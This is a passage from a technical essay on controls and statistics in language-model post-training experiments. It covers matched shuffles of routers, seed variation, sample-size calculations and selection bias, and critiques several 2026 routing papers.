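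Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Foreground-Aware Dataset Distillation via Dual-Path Patch Selection*, found this pattern with images. Dataset distillation condenses a large image collection into a small one that can still train a classifier. Their method, first released in January 2026, either crops an image or squashes the whole image into a square. It crops the images whose main object takes up relatively little space for its category. For comparison, they cropped every image, squashed every image, and sent the same numbers of images down the two paths at random. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-18 classifier on ImageWoof, a set of ten dog breeds, with standard deviations over three evaluations:

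| Arm | 1 image per class (%) | 10 images per class (%) | 50 images per class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop all | 20.9 ± 0.8 | 46.0 ± 1.0 | 68.7 ± 0.9 |
| Squash all | 20.5 ± 0.6 | 44.5 ± 0.5 | 68.9 ± 0.3 |
| Random, same counts | 20.2 ± 0.2 | 45.4 ± 0.9 | 67.8 ± 0.4 |
| Router | 22.4 ± 0.5 | 47.7 ± 1.5 | 69.7 ± 0.6 |

The router beats random routing by 2.2, 2.3 and 1.9 points. Random routing is worse than the better single treatment in every column, so the router's lead over that treatment is smaller, at 1.5, 1.7 and 0.8 points. The experiment is good evidence that object size helps in choosing between cropping and squashing, although the 0.8-point lead is small relative to the spread.

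However, the counts match only at the routing stage. The method routes 300 candidate images per class and then keeps those that a classifier recognises most confidently (4, 40 or 200 in this experiment). The final datasets in the two arms may therefore contain different shares of cropped images. In post-training, the counts should likewise match after any filter that discards examples, because only the remaining examples train the model.

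Language-model routers can also perform worse than a single recipe. *H²SD* tested the router that Li and colleagues proposed in *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing*. Averaged over logic puzzles and mathematics, the router scored 34.6% with Qwen3-30B-A3B and 24.4% with Qwen3-14B. GRPO alone scored higher, at 36.6% and 27.2%. The comparison has no shuffled arm, so the router may still have assigned rollouts better than chance.

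The router has to beat a tuned fixed mixture of recipes as well as the best single recipe. Recipes can help each other during training, so a constant mixture of, say, 90% GRPO and 10% self-distillation may beat both the router and either recipe alone.

A router may also beat random choices without adapting to individual examples. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) examines a router that proposes five alternative ways to run the layers of Qwen3-8B for each question. On a multiple-choice benchmark, at least one of the five proposals gave the right answer for 62.5% of the questions, compared with an average of 45.3% for five random valid proposals that were the same for every question. However, five separately trained routers all converged on the same fixed set of proposals. The set was good, but there was little sign that the router adapted it to the question.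 Shuffling the router's proposals among the questions would have revealed this, because exchanging identical sets would have left the score unchanged.

### Random once or random every time

A random arm can draw a new assignment each time an example appears, or draw one at the start and keep it. An experiment on mixture-of-experts models suggests that the difference can be large. In these models, a small router sends each token to a few of several expert networks. In *Self-Routing*, Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026) asked whether this router has to be learned. They trained language models the size of GPT-2 Small with eight experts per layer, two of which process each token, and changed only how the layers choose the experts.

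| How the layers choose experts | HellaSwag accuracy (%) | PIQA accuracy (%) | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separate experts | 33.3 | 63.0 | 31.6 |
| Learned router | 38.5 | 65.6 | 19.3 |
| New random scores every time | 32.8 | 59.6 | 35.0 |
| Fixed random projection | 38.9 | 65.9 | 20.1 |
| Last eight coordinates | 39.0 | 67.4 | 18.9 |
| Eight randomly chosen coordinates | 39.6 | 66.1 | 17.9 |

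HellaSwag and PIQA test everyday reasoning. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The fixed random projection calculates each expert's score from the token's internal representation, using random numbers that never change. The last two methods use eight of the 768 numbers in that representation as the scores.

With new random scores every time, the model did worse on all three measures than a model without separate experts. With random choices fixed at the start, it did about as well as with a learned router. The fixed choices keep sending similar tokens to the same experts, so the experts can specialise and the rest of the model can learn to produce representations that suit the fixed rule. In this experiment, only consistent, content-dependent routing seems to have mattered, not learning a separate router.

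Fresh random routing had the further disadvantage of choosing experts at random during testing, whereas a post-training router is not used after training. It also spread tokens evenly over the experts, while the learned router sent 45% of them to the busiest expert in an average layer. This uneven use probably did not help the learned router, because the last-eight-coordinates version spread tokens more evenly and did equally well.

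The experiment suggests an additional control for post-training when examples appear more than once. This control would assign each question a random recipe at the start and keep it for the whole run. If it beats a shuffle that changes at every step, part of the router's lead over the shuffle may come from treating questions consistently. The parallel with expert routing is only an analogy, because training recipes all update the same model and do not specialise as experts do.

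### Shuffling within groups or across them

A shuffle can also test how precise an assignment needs to be. In *Router Prior Bias*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (September 2026) studied how post-training should treat the expert choices that a mixture-of-experts model has already learned. Their method records which experts the original model prefers for each training example and nudges the router towards them. It greatly improved Moonlight-16B-A3B, but the gain could have come from the recorded preferences themselves or from applying them gently.

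To separate these explanations, the researchers designed a two-by-two set of controls. The first factor is whether preferences are shuffled between any experts or only between those that the original model often uses together, which the paper calls a community. The second is whether the shuffled preferences only nudge the router (soft) or replace its choice entirely (hard). The researchers trained three of the four combinations. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks after training on mathematics or coding data.

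| Recorded preferences | Enforcement | Mathematics data (%) | Coding data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary SFT) | – | 20.3 | 33.3 |
| Original | Soft | 28.3 | 39.6 |
| Original | Hard | 24.1 | 31.5 |
| Shuffled within communities | Soft | 27.2 | 39.0 |
| Shuffled within communities | Hard | 18.8 | 24.9 |
| Shuffled across all experts | Hard | 3.6 | 18.0 |

All rows are averages over three seeds except the original preferences with hard enforcement, which have one.

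With soft enforcement, shuffling within communities lowers the scores by only 1.0 and 0.6 points, although it changes 46% of the experts at the top of the preference list for mathematics and 60% for coding. The exact experts therefore matter little when enforcement is soft. Making the same shuffled preferences compulsory lowers the scores by another 8.5 and 14.1 points, a drop due to enforcement alone.

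The experiment didn't test a soft nudge towards experts shuffled across communities. Without that condition, we can't tell whether the communities matter under soft enforcement or whether any gentle nudge would help. We also can't estimate the missing result by adding the separate effects of shuffling and enforcement, because the two interact. Shuffling within communities lowers the mathematics score by about 1 point under soft enforcement and by about 5 under hard enforcement. Lee and colleagues also report that keeping the router's parameters close to their original values, without any recorded preferences, scored 27.7% on mathematics, which makes it more plausible that the detailed content of the preferences is unnecessary.

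Shuffling within communities resembles the equal-accuracy shuffle, since both keep a coarse grouping and randomise the finer choice. Using both the full and the restricted shuffle can show which level of detail the method needs. The experiment also shows why experimenters should judge the arms by their test scores and not by how closely their routing resembles the original. Of the four arms compared, the one with the lowest test scores did best on the paper's measure of preserved communities.

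### When a shuffle gives a false positive

A control that permutes a signal can still make a useless signal look useful. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, September 2026) tested this for probes, which are small models that predict whether an image classifier's answer is correct. Adding the classifier's internal routing data often improves such a probe, so researchers tend to conclude that the routing data contain information about errors that is missing from the classifier's output.

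The team kept the real outputs and routing data but replaced the labels. It drew each new label, "right" or "wrong", with a probability that depended only on the classifier's confidence, so the routing data could add no information about the labels beyond what the output already provided. Even so, a small neural-network probe appeared to gain from the routing data in 308 of 600 tests when its only other input was the confidence.

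Shuffling the routing data reduced the problem without removing it. Across four descriptions of the output, real routing data appeared to beat data shuffled among all images in 308 of 1,920 tests (16%), and data shuffled among images with similar outputs in 293 (15%).

Much of the error came from the software's rule for when to stop training. It kept the version of each probe with the best validation accuracy, but the researchers compared the probes by the quality of their probabilities. By that standard, the probe without routing data often stopped too early. When the researchers selected versions by the loss they would report, the false gains over the probe without routing data disappeared, and those over the two shuffles fell to 27 and 26 of 1,920. All arms of a post-training study should likewise use the same checkpoint rule, based on the reported score. Comparing two independently shuffled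 arms is a further check, since any consistent difference between them must come from the procedure.

Shuffling routing data among all images breaks the data's links to both the output and the errors, so a probe can do better with the real data even if those data only repeat what the output already reveals. Shuffling among images with similar outputs approximately preserves the link to the output, so it is closer to a test of whether routing data add information beyond the output.

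Comparing a router with a one-signal rule can mislead for a similar reason. Suppose a router uses self-distillation when none or all of a question's eight rollouts are correct, while the simple rule uses it only when none are. Both use only accuracy, so if the router does better, that shows it has a better rule, not that it needs a richer signal. The equal-accuracy shuffle avoids this mistake because a rule based on accuracy alone gives the same recipe to every example in an equal-accuracy set, so shuffling recipes within the set changes nothing.

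A test corrected for false positives can still miss a real effect. Liang and colleagues added a weak but real signal to the routing data in two settings. The corrected comparison with the probe that had no routing data missed the signal in all 40 trials, while a more elaborate test detected it in 21. The second test involved retraining the probe on 79 reassignments, drawn from a statistical model of which routing data usually accompany which outputs. A post-training study could rarely include 79 shuffled runs, so a router that fails to beat a few shuffled runs may still have a small advantage.

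## How many runs a comparison needs

Many of the gaps in the experiments above are a point or two, and two runs of the same method can easily differ by that much. Chance enters a comparison in four places.

| Source of chance | What varies | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Order of the examples, sampled rollouts, any newly added parameters | More training runs |
| Sampled answers | The answers a trained model happens to give | More answers per question |
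| Questions | Which problems the benchmark happens to contain | More questions, and the same ones for both arms |
| Evaluation setup | Prompt, sampling settings, software, hardware | The same setup for both arms |

### Noise in the test

If a model answers each of AIME24's 30 problems once and gets half right, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the chance error) is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30), or about 9 percentage points. This is equivalent to almost three problems.

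*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits this error into prediction noise, which comes from randomness in the model's answers, and data noise, which comes from which questions happen to be in the benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has 30 problems, and the model solves half of them 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Prediction noise is then 5.5 points and data noise is 7.3, which combine to √(5.5² + 7.3²) ≈ 9.1. Sampling 16 answers per problem cuts prediction noise to 1.4 points, but the total is still 7.4 because the benchmark still has only 30 problems. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book on RL post-training, describes a ranking based on 36 test samples that changed when the test grew to 500.

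Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated nine trained models 20 times each, changing only the seed for sampling answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst evaluation runs, because the standard deviation for independent answers to 30 problems, the size of AIME24, cannot exceed 9.1 points. In their later tests, with ten runs per model, the standard deviation on AIME24 was usually between 3 and 8 points. They recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks this small.

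The evaluation setup also affected scores. Changing the sampling temperature moved them by up to 15 points, and instruction-tuned models did worse without the prompt format they were trained on. Two evaluation programs gave one model the same AIME24 score but gave another model 22.2% and 17.7%. One model's score varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters, even after averaging over seeds. Part of that variation was probably chance, because with ten passes and a standard deviation of 6 points between passes, the best and worst of five identical clusters would differ by more than 4 points on average.

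When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested released models in a single setup, many of the reported gains from RL disappeared. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.7% on AIME24, and Open-RS1, a version with further RL, scored 28.9%. DeepScaleR, another RL version, reached 37.0%. Its 8.3-point lead over the starting model is about 3.2 standard errors, so the released DeepScaleR model is better on these problems. But all ten evaluation passes tested the same trained model, so they don't measure how much the score would vary if DeepScaleR were trained again.

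### Noise in the training

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model three times, with different seeds, to reason in Greek. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They had already built several new training sets to improve the score, and every difference they had been interpreting was smaller than the 7.7 points between the best and worst seeds.

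Other measurements of the variation between runs differ widely. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that two RL runs of one recipe differed by at most 2.1 points on every benchmark except GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where they differed by 4.0. The standard deviation was between 0.6 and 1.0 points in *MLToolBench* (2026), which trains agents for machine-learning tasks, but about 22 points for plain GRPO in the Countdown experiment. Experimenters therefore have to measure the variation for their own model, task and recipe.

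Sampling more answers cannot replace training more models. If one training run has a standard deviation of σ from its seed, and one pass over the benchmark adds τ from sampled answers, the score of one trained model averaged over *k* passes has the standard deviation

*s* = √(σ² + τ² ÷ *k*)

With σ = 1 and τ = 5, *s* is 5.1 points for one pass, 1.6 for 16 passes and 1.1 for 100, and it never falls below 1.0 however many passes are run. Training four models and testing each with 16 passes gives an average with a standard error of 0.8, which is lower than any number of passes on a single model can give.

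### From noise to a number of runs

If each arm has *n* independent runs, and the arms' scores have standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂, the standard error of the gap between their averages is

SE = √((*s*₁² + *s*₂²) ÷ *n*)

For a test at the 5% level, the measured gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of that, the true gap *d* must be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.80 in total. If both arms have the same standard deviation *s*, solving for *n* gives

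*n* = 2 × 2.80² × *s*² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 *s*² ÷ *d*²

These are the runs needed per arm:

| Standard deviation *s* | Gap of 0.3 points | Gap of 0.5 points | Gap of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44 | 16 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 175 | 63 | 16 |
| 4.4 | 3,378 | 1,216 | 304 |

The rule slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is small, because it treats *s* as known. With four runs per arm and a gap of 2*s*, the chance of detecting the gap is about 65%. Adding one run per arm roughly corrects for this.

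In the invented example of eight arms, with *s* at 0.5, detecting the router's 1.3-point lead over the matched shuffle would take about four runs per arm, including the extra one. Detecting the 0.2-point benefit of a schedule that reacts to the run would take about 100. Few teams can do that many, so most papers will have to leave such a small effect undecided. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that, for a 90% chance of detection, they would need about 11 runs per arm for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points, but they could not do enough runs for either.

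The formula also assumes that scores scatter fairly evenly around their average. Two of the three Greek runs were close together and the other was about 7.6 points lower. If a third of runs collapse like that, two identical arms with three runs each will have different numbers of collapsed runs about two thirds of the time. Each extra collapse lowers an arm's average by about 2.5 points. With so few runs, individual scores are more informative than a mean and standard deviation.

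### Pairing by question and by seed

When both arms answer the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores and leaves the gap mostly unchanged. An analyst can use this by calculating the difference on each question and averaging the differences. Suppose two models each solve half of 500 questions. Treating their scores as independent gives a standard error of 3.2 points for the gap. If the models disagree on only 10% of the questions, the standard error of the averaged differences is 1.4 points.

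Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons, so sampling more answers per question can make them much more precise. The analyst should still average the answers to each question before calculating the standard error, because answers to the same question are not independent. Sixteen answers to each of 30 problems should therefore be treated as 30 averages rather than 480 separate results. Understated standard errors appear to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines produce standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small.

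Pairing by training seed means giving both arms the same seeds and comparing the runs seed by seed. It helps if a seed that is bad for one arm also tends to be bad for the other, as in the Countdown experiment. But the arms generate different rollouts after the first update, so the shared seed may soon stop mattering.

*Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compares a new RL method with DAPO on the average of 14 benchmarks. With three shared seeds, the gains over DAPO were 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points. The paired 95% interval for the mean gain is 1.64 to 4.65 points, so three seeds were enough to establish a gap of this size. The unpaired interval is narrower, about 2.4 to 3.9, because DAPO's best seed was the new method's worst. Experimenters should choose between the two analyses before seeing the scores, since picking the narrower interval afterwards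 would overstate the precision.

### Adaptive mutual distillation

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Mutual Distillation for Balanced Multi-Task Post-Training of Large Language Models*, report scores for every seed, so their comparison is a good worked example. They train two copies of a model together on mathematics, medicine, law and general instructions. One copy samples tasks in proportion to the available data, and the other samples small tasks more often. Each copy learns from written answers and from the other's token predictions. Every 1,000 steps, the adaptive method runs three short trials with lower, unchanged and higher weights on this mutual teaching. It then uses validation scores to choose a weight for each task and direction of teaching.

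The strongest fixed-weight rival keeps the weight at 0.2. It still uses validation scores to decide which copy teaches the other on each task, so the comparison tests only whether adapting the weights adds anything. These are the averages over six benchmarks for Llama-3.2-1B:

| Task sampling | Weights | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Fixed | 24.38 | 24.52 | 24.16 | 24.35 ± 0.18 |
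| Proportional | Adaptive | 25.03 | 24.32 | 24.44 | 24.60 ± 0.38 |
| More from small tasks | Fixed | 24.51 | 24.40 | 24.45 | 24.45 ± 0.06 |
| More from small tasks | Adaptive | 24.54 | 24.70 | 24.52 | 24.59 ± 0.10 |

With proportional sampling, the unrounded gap is 0.24 points and its standard error is √((0.38² + 0.18²) ÷ 3) ≈ 0.24, a ratio of 1.0. With the other sampling, the gap is 0.13 and the standard error 0.065, a ratio of about 2.0. With three runs per arm, a gap is significant at the 5% level only if the ratio exceeds about 2.8. The 95% intervals, −0.43 to 0.92 and −0.05 to 0.31, include zero, so both are compatible with no benefit. Pairing the runs by seed lowers the larger ratio to 1.6.

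By the sample-size rule, detecting gaps of these sizes would take about 24 and 6 runs per arm. Those numbers are rough because, with only three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. The 0.13-point gap is also tiny in practice. It is equivalent to four more correct answers on the 500-question mathematics test, with no change on the other five benchmarks.

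The evidence for the adaptive method is stronger when it is compared with a simpler method that keeps the weight at 0.4 in both directions. The adaptive method leads by 0.70 and 0.42 points, with ratios of about 3.0 and 2.6.

The paper's main table uses only seed 42 for this model. With proportional sampling, that seed gave the best of the three adaptive scores. The better adaptive copy leads the better fixed-weight copy by 0.52 points in the table, but by roughly 0.15 points when averaged over the three seeds. The corresponding leads on two other models, 0.26 and 0.45 points, come from single runs.

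### When the setup matters more than the training

A model that repairs software works through a harness, a program that lets it search files, edit code and run tests. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by SFT and then by RL on recorded attempts from four harnesses. One RL arm calculated GRPO advantages separately for each harness, and the other pooled the harnesses. On 500 test tasks, RL raised the average solve rate over the same four harnesses by 0.48 points with separate advantages and 0.77 with pooled ones. Solve rates differed far more between harnesses, averaging 2.1% in the worst and 9.3% in the best.

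Every arm used the same harnesses, so the 7.1-point difference between harnesses does not bias this comparison. If the arms had used different harnesses, that difference could have obscured a training gain. The gain also depended on the harness. With pooled advantages, it was 1.8 points in one and zero in another.

The 95% interval for the 0.77-point gain runs from 0.03 to 1.52. After correction for five comparisons, the interval includes zero. In a fifth harness, absent from training, the gains were −0.03 and 0.13 points.

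Le and colleagues also found that two identical evaluations disagreed on about 6% of task outcomes because the server grouped requests differently. With one attempt per task, this disagreement alone gives the difference between two identical models' scores a standard error of about 1.1 points, which is larger than either RL gain.

In the unfamiliar harness, pooling beat separate advantages by 0.62 points with the original training seed. Two more seeds gave differences of +0.05 and −0.20, which brought the average down to 0.16. The paper's 95% interval for this average, −0.41 to 0.72, reflects chance in the tasks but treats the three training seeds as fixed. A claim that a method will work in a new training run needs an interval based on the spread between seeds, which is wider here, at about −0.9 to 1.2.

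### Picking the best result

Training runs save checkpoints, copies of the model at different stages, and some papers report whichever scored highest on the test. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent errors, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. On AIME24, with a standard deviation of 5 points per pass, that is almost 8 points. In practice the errors are partly shared, so the bias is smaller.

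Picking the best checkpoint in both arms doesn't always cancel the selection bias, because a method gains more from it when its scores fluctuate more or when it has more checkpoints. The best of five scores is expected to exceed the mean by about 1.2 standard deviations, and the best of twenty by about 1.9.

Tuning on the test set has the same effect. If a team tries twenty thresholds for its router and reports the best test score, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points can produce a gain of 0.9 points even if the threshold makes no difference. Choosing checkpoints and settings on separate validation problems avoids this, because luck on those problems doesn't carry over to the test. A team can also use the final checkpoint of every run. *MLToolBench* does this for all three training seeds and doesn't use test scores to choose among them.

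### A plan fixed in advance

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, wrote down their evaluation rules before starting the runs those rules applied to. They studied a mismatch in RL between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains the model, which assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Reweighting each token corrects for this, but a few very large weights can destabilise training. Their method, CIS, caps each weight at a level that depends on the model's confidence in the token.

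| Decision | What the plan fixed | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding score | Accuracy on held-out problems at the final checkpoint | Picking the best checkpoint, or switching to training reward |
| Threshold for the cap | One of three values: 1.6, 2.3 or 3.1 | An open-ended search |
| Numerical floor for the cap | 0.005, based on how precisely the software stores probabilities | Adjusting it to improve the score |
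| Training settings | The same for every arm | Tuning the training for one arm |
| Ablations | One change each | Confusing the effects of two changes |
| Training runs | Three seeds for the main comparison and key ablations | Adding seeds until the result looks good |

On the first of three models, CIS averaged 34.78% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 30.99% for no correction and 34.18% for IcePop, the next-best method. Its lead over no correction is about 20 standard errors, but its lead over IcePop is only 1.7. CIS also beat IcePop on the other two models. Averaged over all three, its lead over IcePop is 0.64 points, or about 2.4 standard errors, which is moderately good evidence of a small advantage.

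The comparison was still not entirely fair, because Yu and colleagues chose CIS's threshold of 2.3 on the first model but left the rivals at their default settings. The paper acknowledges this limitation. With the other two planned thresholds, CIS scored 33.89% and 33.35%, both below IcePop. At 2.3, leaving out the first model reduces CIS's lead over IcePop to 1.8 standard errors. Planning three settings for each rival as well would have made the test fairer.

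For a router, a similar plan would specify the matched shuffle as the main comparison and set the number of seeds from a pilot estimate of *s*. It would also include a rule for failed runs, because a researcher who has already seen the scores might exclude a collapsed run from one arm as a software fault but keep a similar run in the other. Le and colleagues had a rule to exclude attempts that failed for technical reasons, but to analyse a combination of model and harness only if at least 95% of its attempts had a valid result.

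## Two routing papers checked against the controls

*From Rollouts to Recipes* (Yifei Li et al., September 2026) introduces Self-Routing, which assigns whole questions to recipes and is unrelated to the mixture-of-experts paper of that name. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (Gengsheng Li et al., April 2026) introduces sample-routed policy optimization (SRPO), which assigns individual rollouts. Both methods had the highest average in every main comparison, but neither team ran a matched shuffle of its router.

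### How Self-Routing chooses a recipe

Yifei Li and colleagues trained six Qwen models on mathematics problems. Each model generates eight rollouts per question, and the router computes two signals from them, accuracy and confidence. Accuracy is the share of correct rollouts. Confidence is high when the model concentrates its next-token probabilities on fewer tokens than it does for other questions in the batch.

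The router uses three bell curves, centred on accuracies of 0, 0.5 and 1, to measure how far a question counts as failed, mixed or solved, so it has no sharp accuracy thresholds. A question with two correct rollouts out of eight, for example, counts as 56% failed and 44% mixed. The router combines these figures with confidence to give each recipe a probability, then samples one recipe using those probabilities.

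| Recipe | What the update does | Questions it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Reinforces correct rollouts and discourages wrong ones | Mixed results |
| Self-distillation | Imitates a solution the model wrote when shown the answer | Failed, with low confidence |
| Regularisation | Keeps the model close to a reference copy | Solved, with high confidence |
| Skipping | Nothing | Failed, with high confidence |

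In the second recipe, which the paper calls OPSD, the model writes its solutions once, before training, and then imitates them. This amounts to SFT on self-written solutions and differs from the OPSD described earlier, in which the teacher scores the student's current rollouts.

The published formulas also do not match the description. The score for self-distillation is the "failed" share multiplied by one minus a low-confidence signal, so it would favour confident failures over unconfident ones. Either the formula or the description is probably a mistake, and anyone replicating the method would need the code to tell which.

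### What the main comparison settles

These are the averages over four mathematics benchmarks and two tests of science and general knowledge:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Self-distillation | Self-Routing | Lead over self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.6 | 30.1 | 30.6 | 32.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44.1 | 47.9 | 49.8 | 53.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.0 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 73.7 | 3.3 |
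| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 17.5 | 19.6 | 20.2 | 22.6 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 40.6 | 47.4 | 50.8 | 55.1 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.8 | 79.8 | 83.0 | 86.6 | 3.6 |

The paper gives no training seeds or confidence intervals. Self-Routing's wins over self-distillation on all six models partly make up for this, because they would happen only once in 64 times if the two methods were equally good. The team designed the router after looking at Qwen3-4B's scores on the same groups of benchmarks, which could have favoured the router on that model, but Self-Routing's lead is about as large on several of the others. On Qwen3-4B, a DAPO-style version of RL averaged 75.6% on the four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 73.0% for plain GRPO, 77.3% for self-distillation and 80.9% for Self-Routing.

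The starting scores are a problem. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Technical Report*, give the developer's own results for three of these models, with thinking mode on and off. On MATH-500, the untrained models in the routing paper scored far below both:

| Model | Official, thinking on | Official, thinking off | Untrained, routing paper | After Self-Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 77.6 | 55.2 | 35.7 | 45.8 |
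| Qwen3-1.7B | 93.4 | 73.0 | 44.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.0 | 84.8 | 54.4 | 69.8 |

Even after training, each model scored lower on MATH-500 than its official version with thinking off. Yet the untrained Qwen3-4B scored 66.9% on the much harder AIME24, close to the official 73.8% with thinking on and far above the 25.0% with it off. A model that solves two thirds of AIME24 should not fail almost half of MATH-500, so the likely cause is a fault in the MATH-500 evaluation, such as poor answer extraction. Re-scoring the saved answers would check this without any further training.

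The fault probably doesn't explain the router's advantage. Without MATH-500, its lead over self-distillation on Qwen3-4B falls only from 3.3 to 3.2 points. On AIME24, Self-Routing reached 83.6%, well above the official score.

### Self-Routing's random and accuracy-based arms

Yifei Li's team compared the router with three simpler rules on Qwen3-4B, which is more than most routing papers do. One rule picked a single recipe at random for each round of training. The other two, described earlier, filled the same quotas for each recipe, one at random and one by accuracy. Both random rules did poorly, while the accuracy-based rule scored higher than self-distillation alone and came close to the full router. The paper reports these scores only in a bar chart.

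The random quotas are close to the router's average shares, but the router's shares changed a great deal during the run:

| Recipe | Random arm (%) | Router's average (%) | Router's share over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularisation | 30 | 25.5 | Low at first, the largest late in the run |
| GRPO | 30 | 30.8 | Low at first, highest in the middle |
| Self-distillation | 30 | 30.4 | Over 50% at first, then falling |
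| Skipping | 10 | 13.3 | Fairly low throughout, lower near the end |

The random arm therefore assigned 30% of its early questions to regularisation, when the model had little worth preserving, and continued with self-distillation long after the router had mostly stopped. The router's lead over the random arm may partly reflect a better schedule.

The accuracy-based arm doesn't have this problem, because the random arm is in effect a matched shuffle of it. The large gap between the two arms is the paper's best evidence that assignment matters.

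It's less clear which assignment worked. According to the paper, the accuracy-based arm regularised the 30% of questions with the lowest accuracy, used GRPO on the next 30% and self-distillation on the 30% after that, and skipped the top 10%. Self-Routing does nearly the opposite, using self-distillation for questions the model fails and regularisation for those it reliably solves. If the description is right, two nearly opposite assignments worked about equally well, and the paper's explanation of why routing helps must be wrong. More likely, the description reverses the ranking. If the quotas actually run from highest accuracy to lowest, they follow Self-Routing's logic, with regularisation at the top and skipping at the bottom. Again, the code would show which order was used.

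A separate set of ablations gives exact scores on the four mathematics benchmarks. The full router averaged 80.9%, compared with 79.6% for routing on accuracy alone and 74.2% for routing on confidence alone. Accuracy-only routing provides 2.3 points of the router's 3.6-point lead over self-distillation, and adding confidence provides the other 1.3. One AIME problem is worth 0.83 points of this average, so 1.3 points is about one and a half problems. Using confidence without calibrating it against the batch scored 79.0%, lower than routing on accuracy alone. Without repeated runs, none of these small differences is strong evidence. Another variant, "w/o behavior assignment", scored 77.8%, but the paper doesn't define it.

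As a diagnostic before designing the router, the team selected half the training questions in several ways and trained Qwen3-4B on each selection with GRPO and with self-distillation. The scores are again averages over the four mathematics benchmarks.

| Half of the questions | GRPO (%) | Self-distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.9 | 74.8 |
| Low accuracy and low confidence | 71.8 | 76.9 |
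| Mixed results | 76.2 | 75.5 |

This directly tests whether the best recipe depends on the question. It supports self-distillation for unconfident failures, where the advantage is 5.1 points. The case for sending mixed questions to GRPO rests on a 0.7-point difference, which could easily be chance. GRPO trained on the mixed half also beat GRPO trained on the full set by 3.2 points, so simply filtering for mixed questions would have made a stronger single-recipe baseline.

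### What Self-Routing costs

In the FLOP units introduced earlier, GRPO takes 64.0 per question with eight rollouts. The paper's estimate for Self-Routing is

16 (rollouts) + 14.8 (GRPO) + 2.4 (self-distillation) + 1.5 (regularisation) ≈ 34.7

That is 46% less than GRPO, but self-distillation, the closest competing method, uses 24.0. Self-Routing beats self-distillation by 3.3 points but uses about 45% more compute. The paper acknowledges that Self-Routing does not use the least compute, but it does not test self-distillation with the same amount.

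The true gap may be wider. The 24.0 units for self-distillation include 16 for generating rollouts, which a model doesn't need to imitate stored solutions. Without them, self-distillation takes 8 units and Self-Routing takes 4.3 times as much. A developer could use the difference to write and train on several solutions per question. The estimate also counts only one sequence per question for regularisation. If regularisation uses all eight rollouts, as the implementation notes suggest, Self-Routing's total rises to about 45 units, not counting the reference model's own pass.

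### The next run for Self-Routing

The main uncertainty is whether the full router's gain comes from its schedule or from how it routes individual questions. The schedule begins mostly with imitation and moves on to GRPO, much like the standard recipe. A fixed run of self-distillation followed by GRPO, the paper's nearest equivalent to that recipe, might achieve much of the gain.

The decisive test that needs the least compute is a matched shuffle on Qwen3-1.7B, where Self-Routing's lead over self-distillation is as large as on Qwen3-4B and each token takes less than half the FLOPs. If the shuffled arm scores close to the router, the schedule explains the gain. If it drops to the level of self-distillation or below, the assignments matter. With a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, detecting a 3-point gap would take about three runs per arm. Testing whether confidence adds anything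 would require the equal-accuracy shuffle and about 11 runs per arm to detect a gap of 1.3 points.

### How SRPO routes rollouts

SRPO routes rollouts by a simpler signal, sending correct ones to GRPO and failed ones to SDPO, whose teacher also sees a successful rollout for the same question. If all eight rollouts fail, they go to GRPO, which provides no training signal for them either. SRPO therefore changes how the model learns from failures on questions it sometimes solves, not on those it always fails.

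The method also gives more weight to tokens for which the teacher's prediction has low entropy, meaning little uncertainty. Each weight is proportional to e⁻ᴴ, where *H* is the entropy. A token with entropy 0.5 gets about 4.5 times the weight of one with entropy 2.0.

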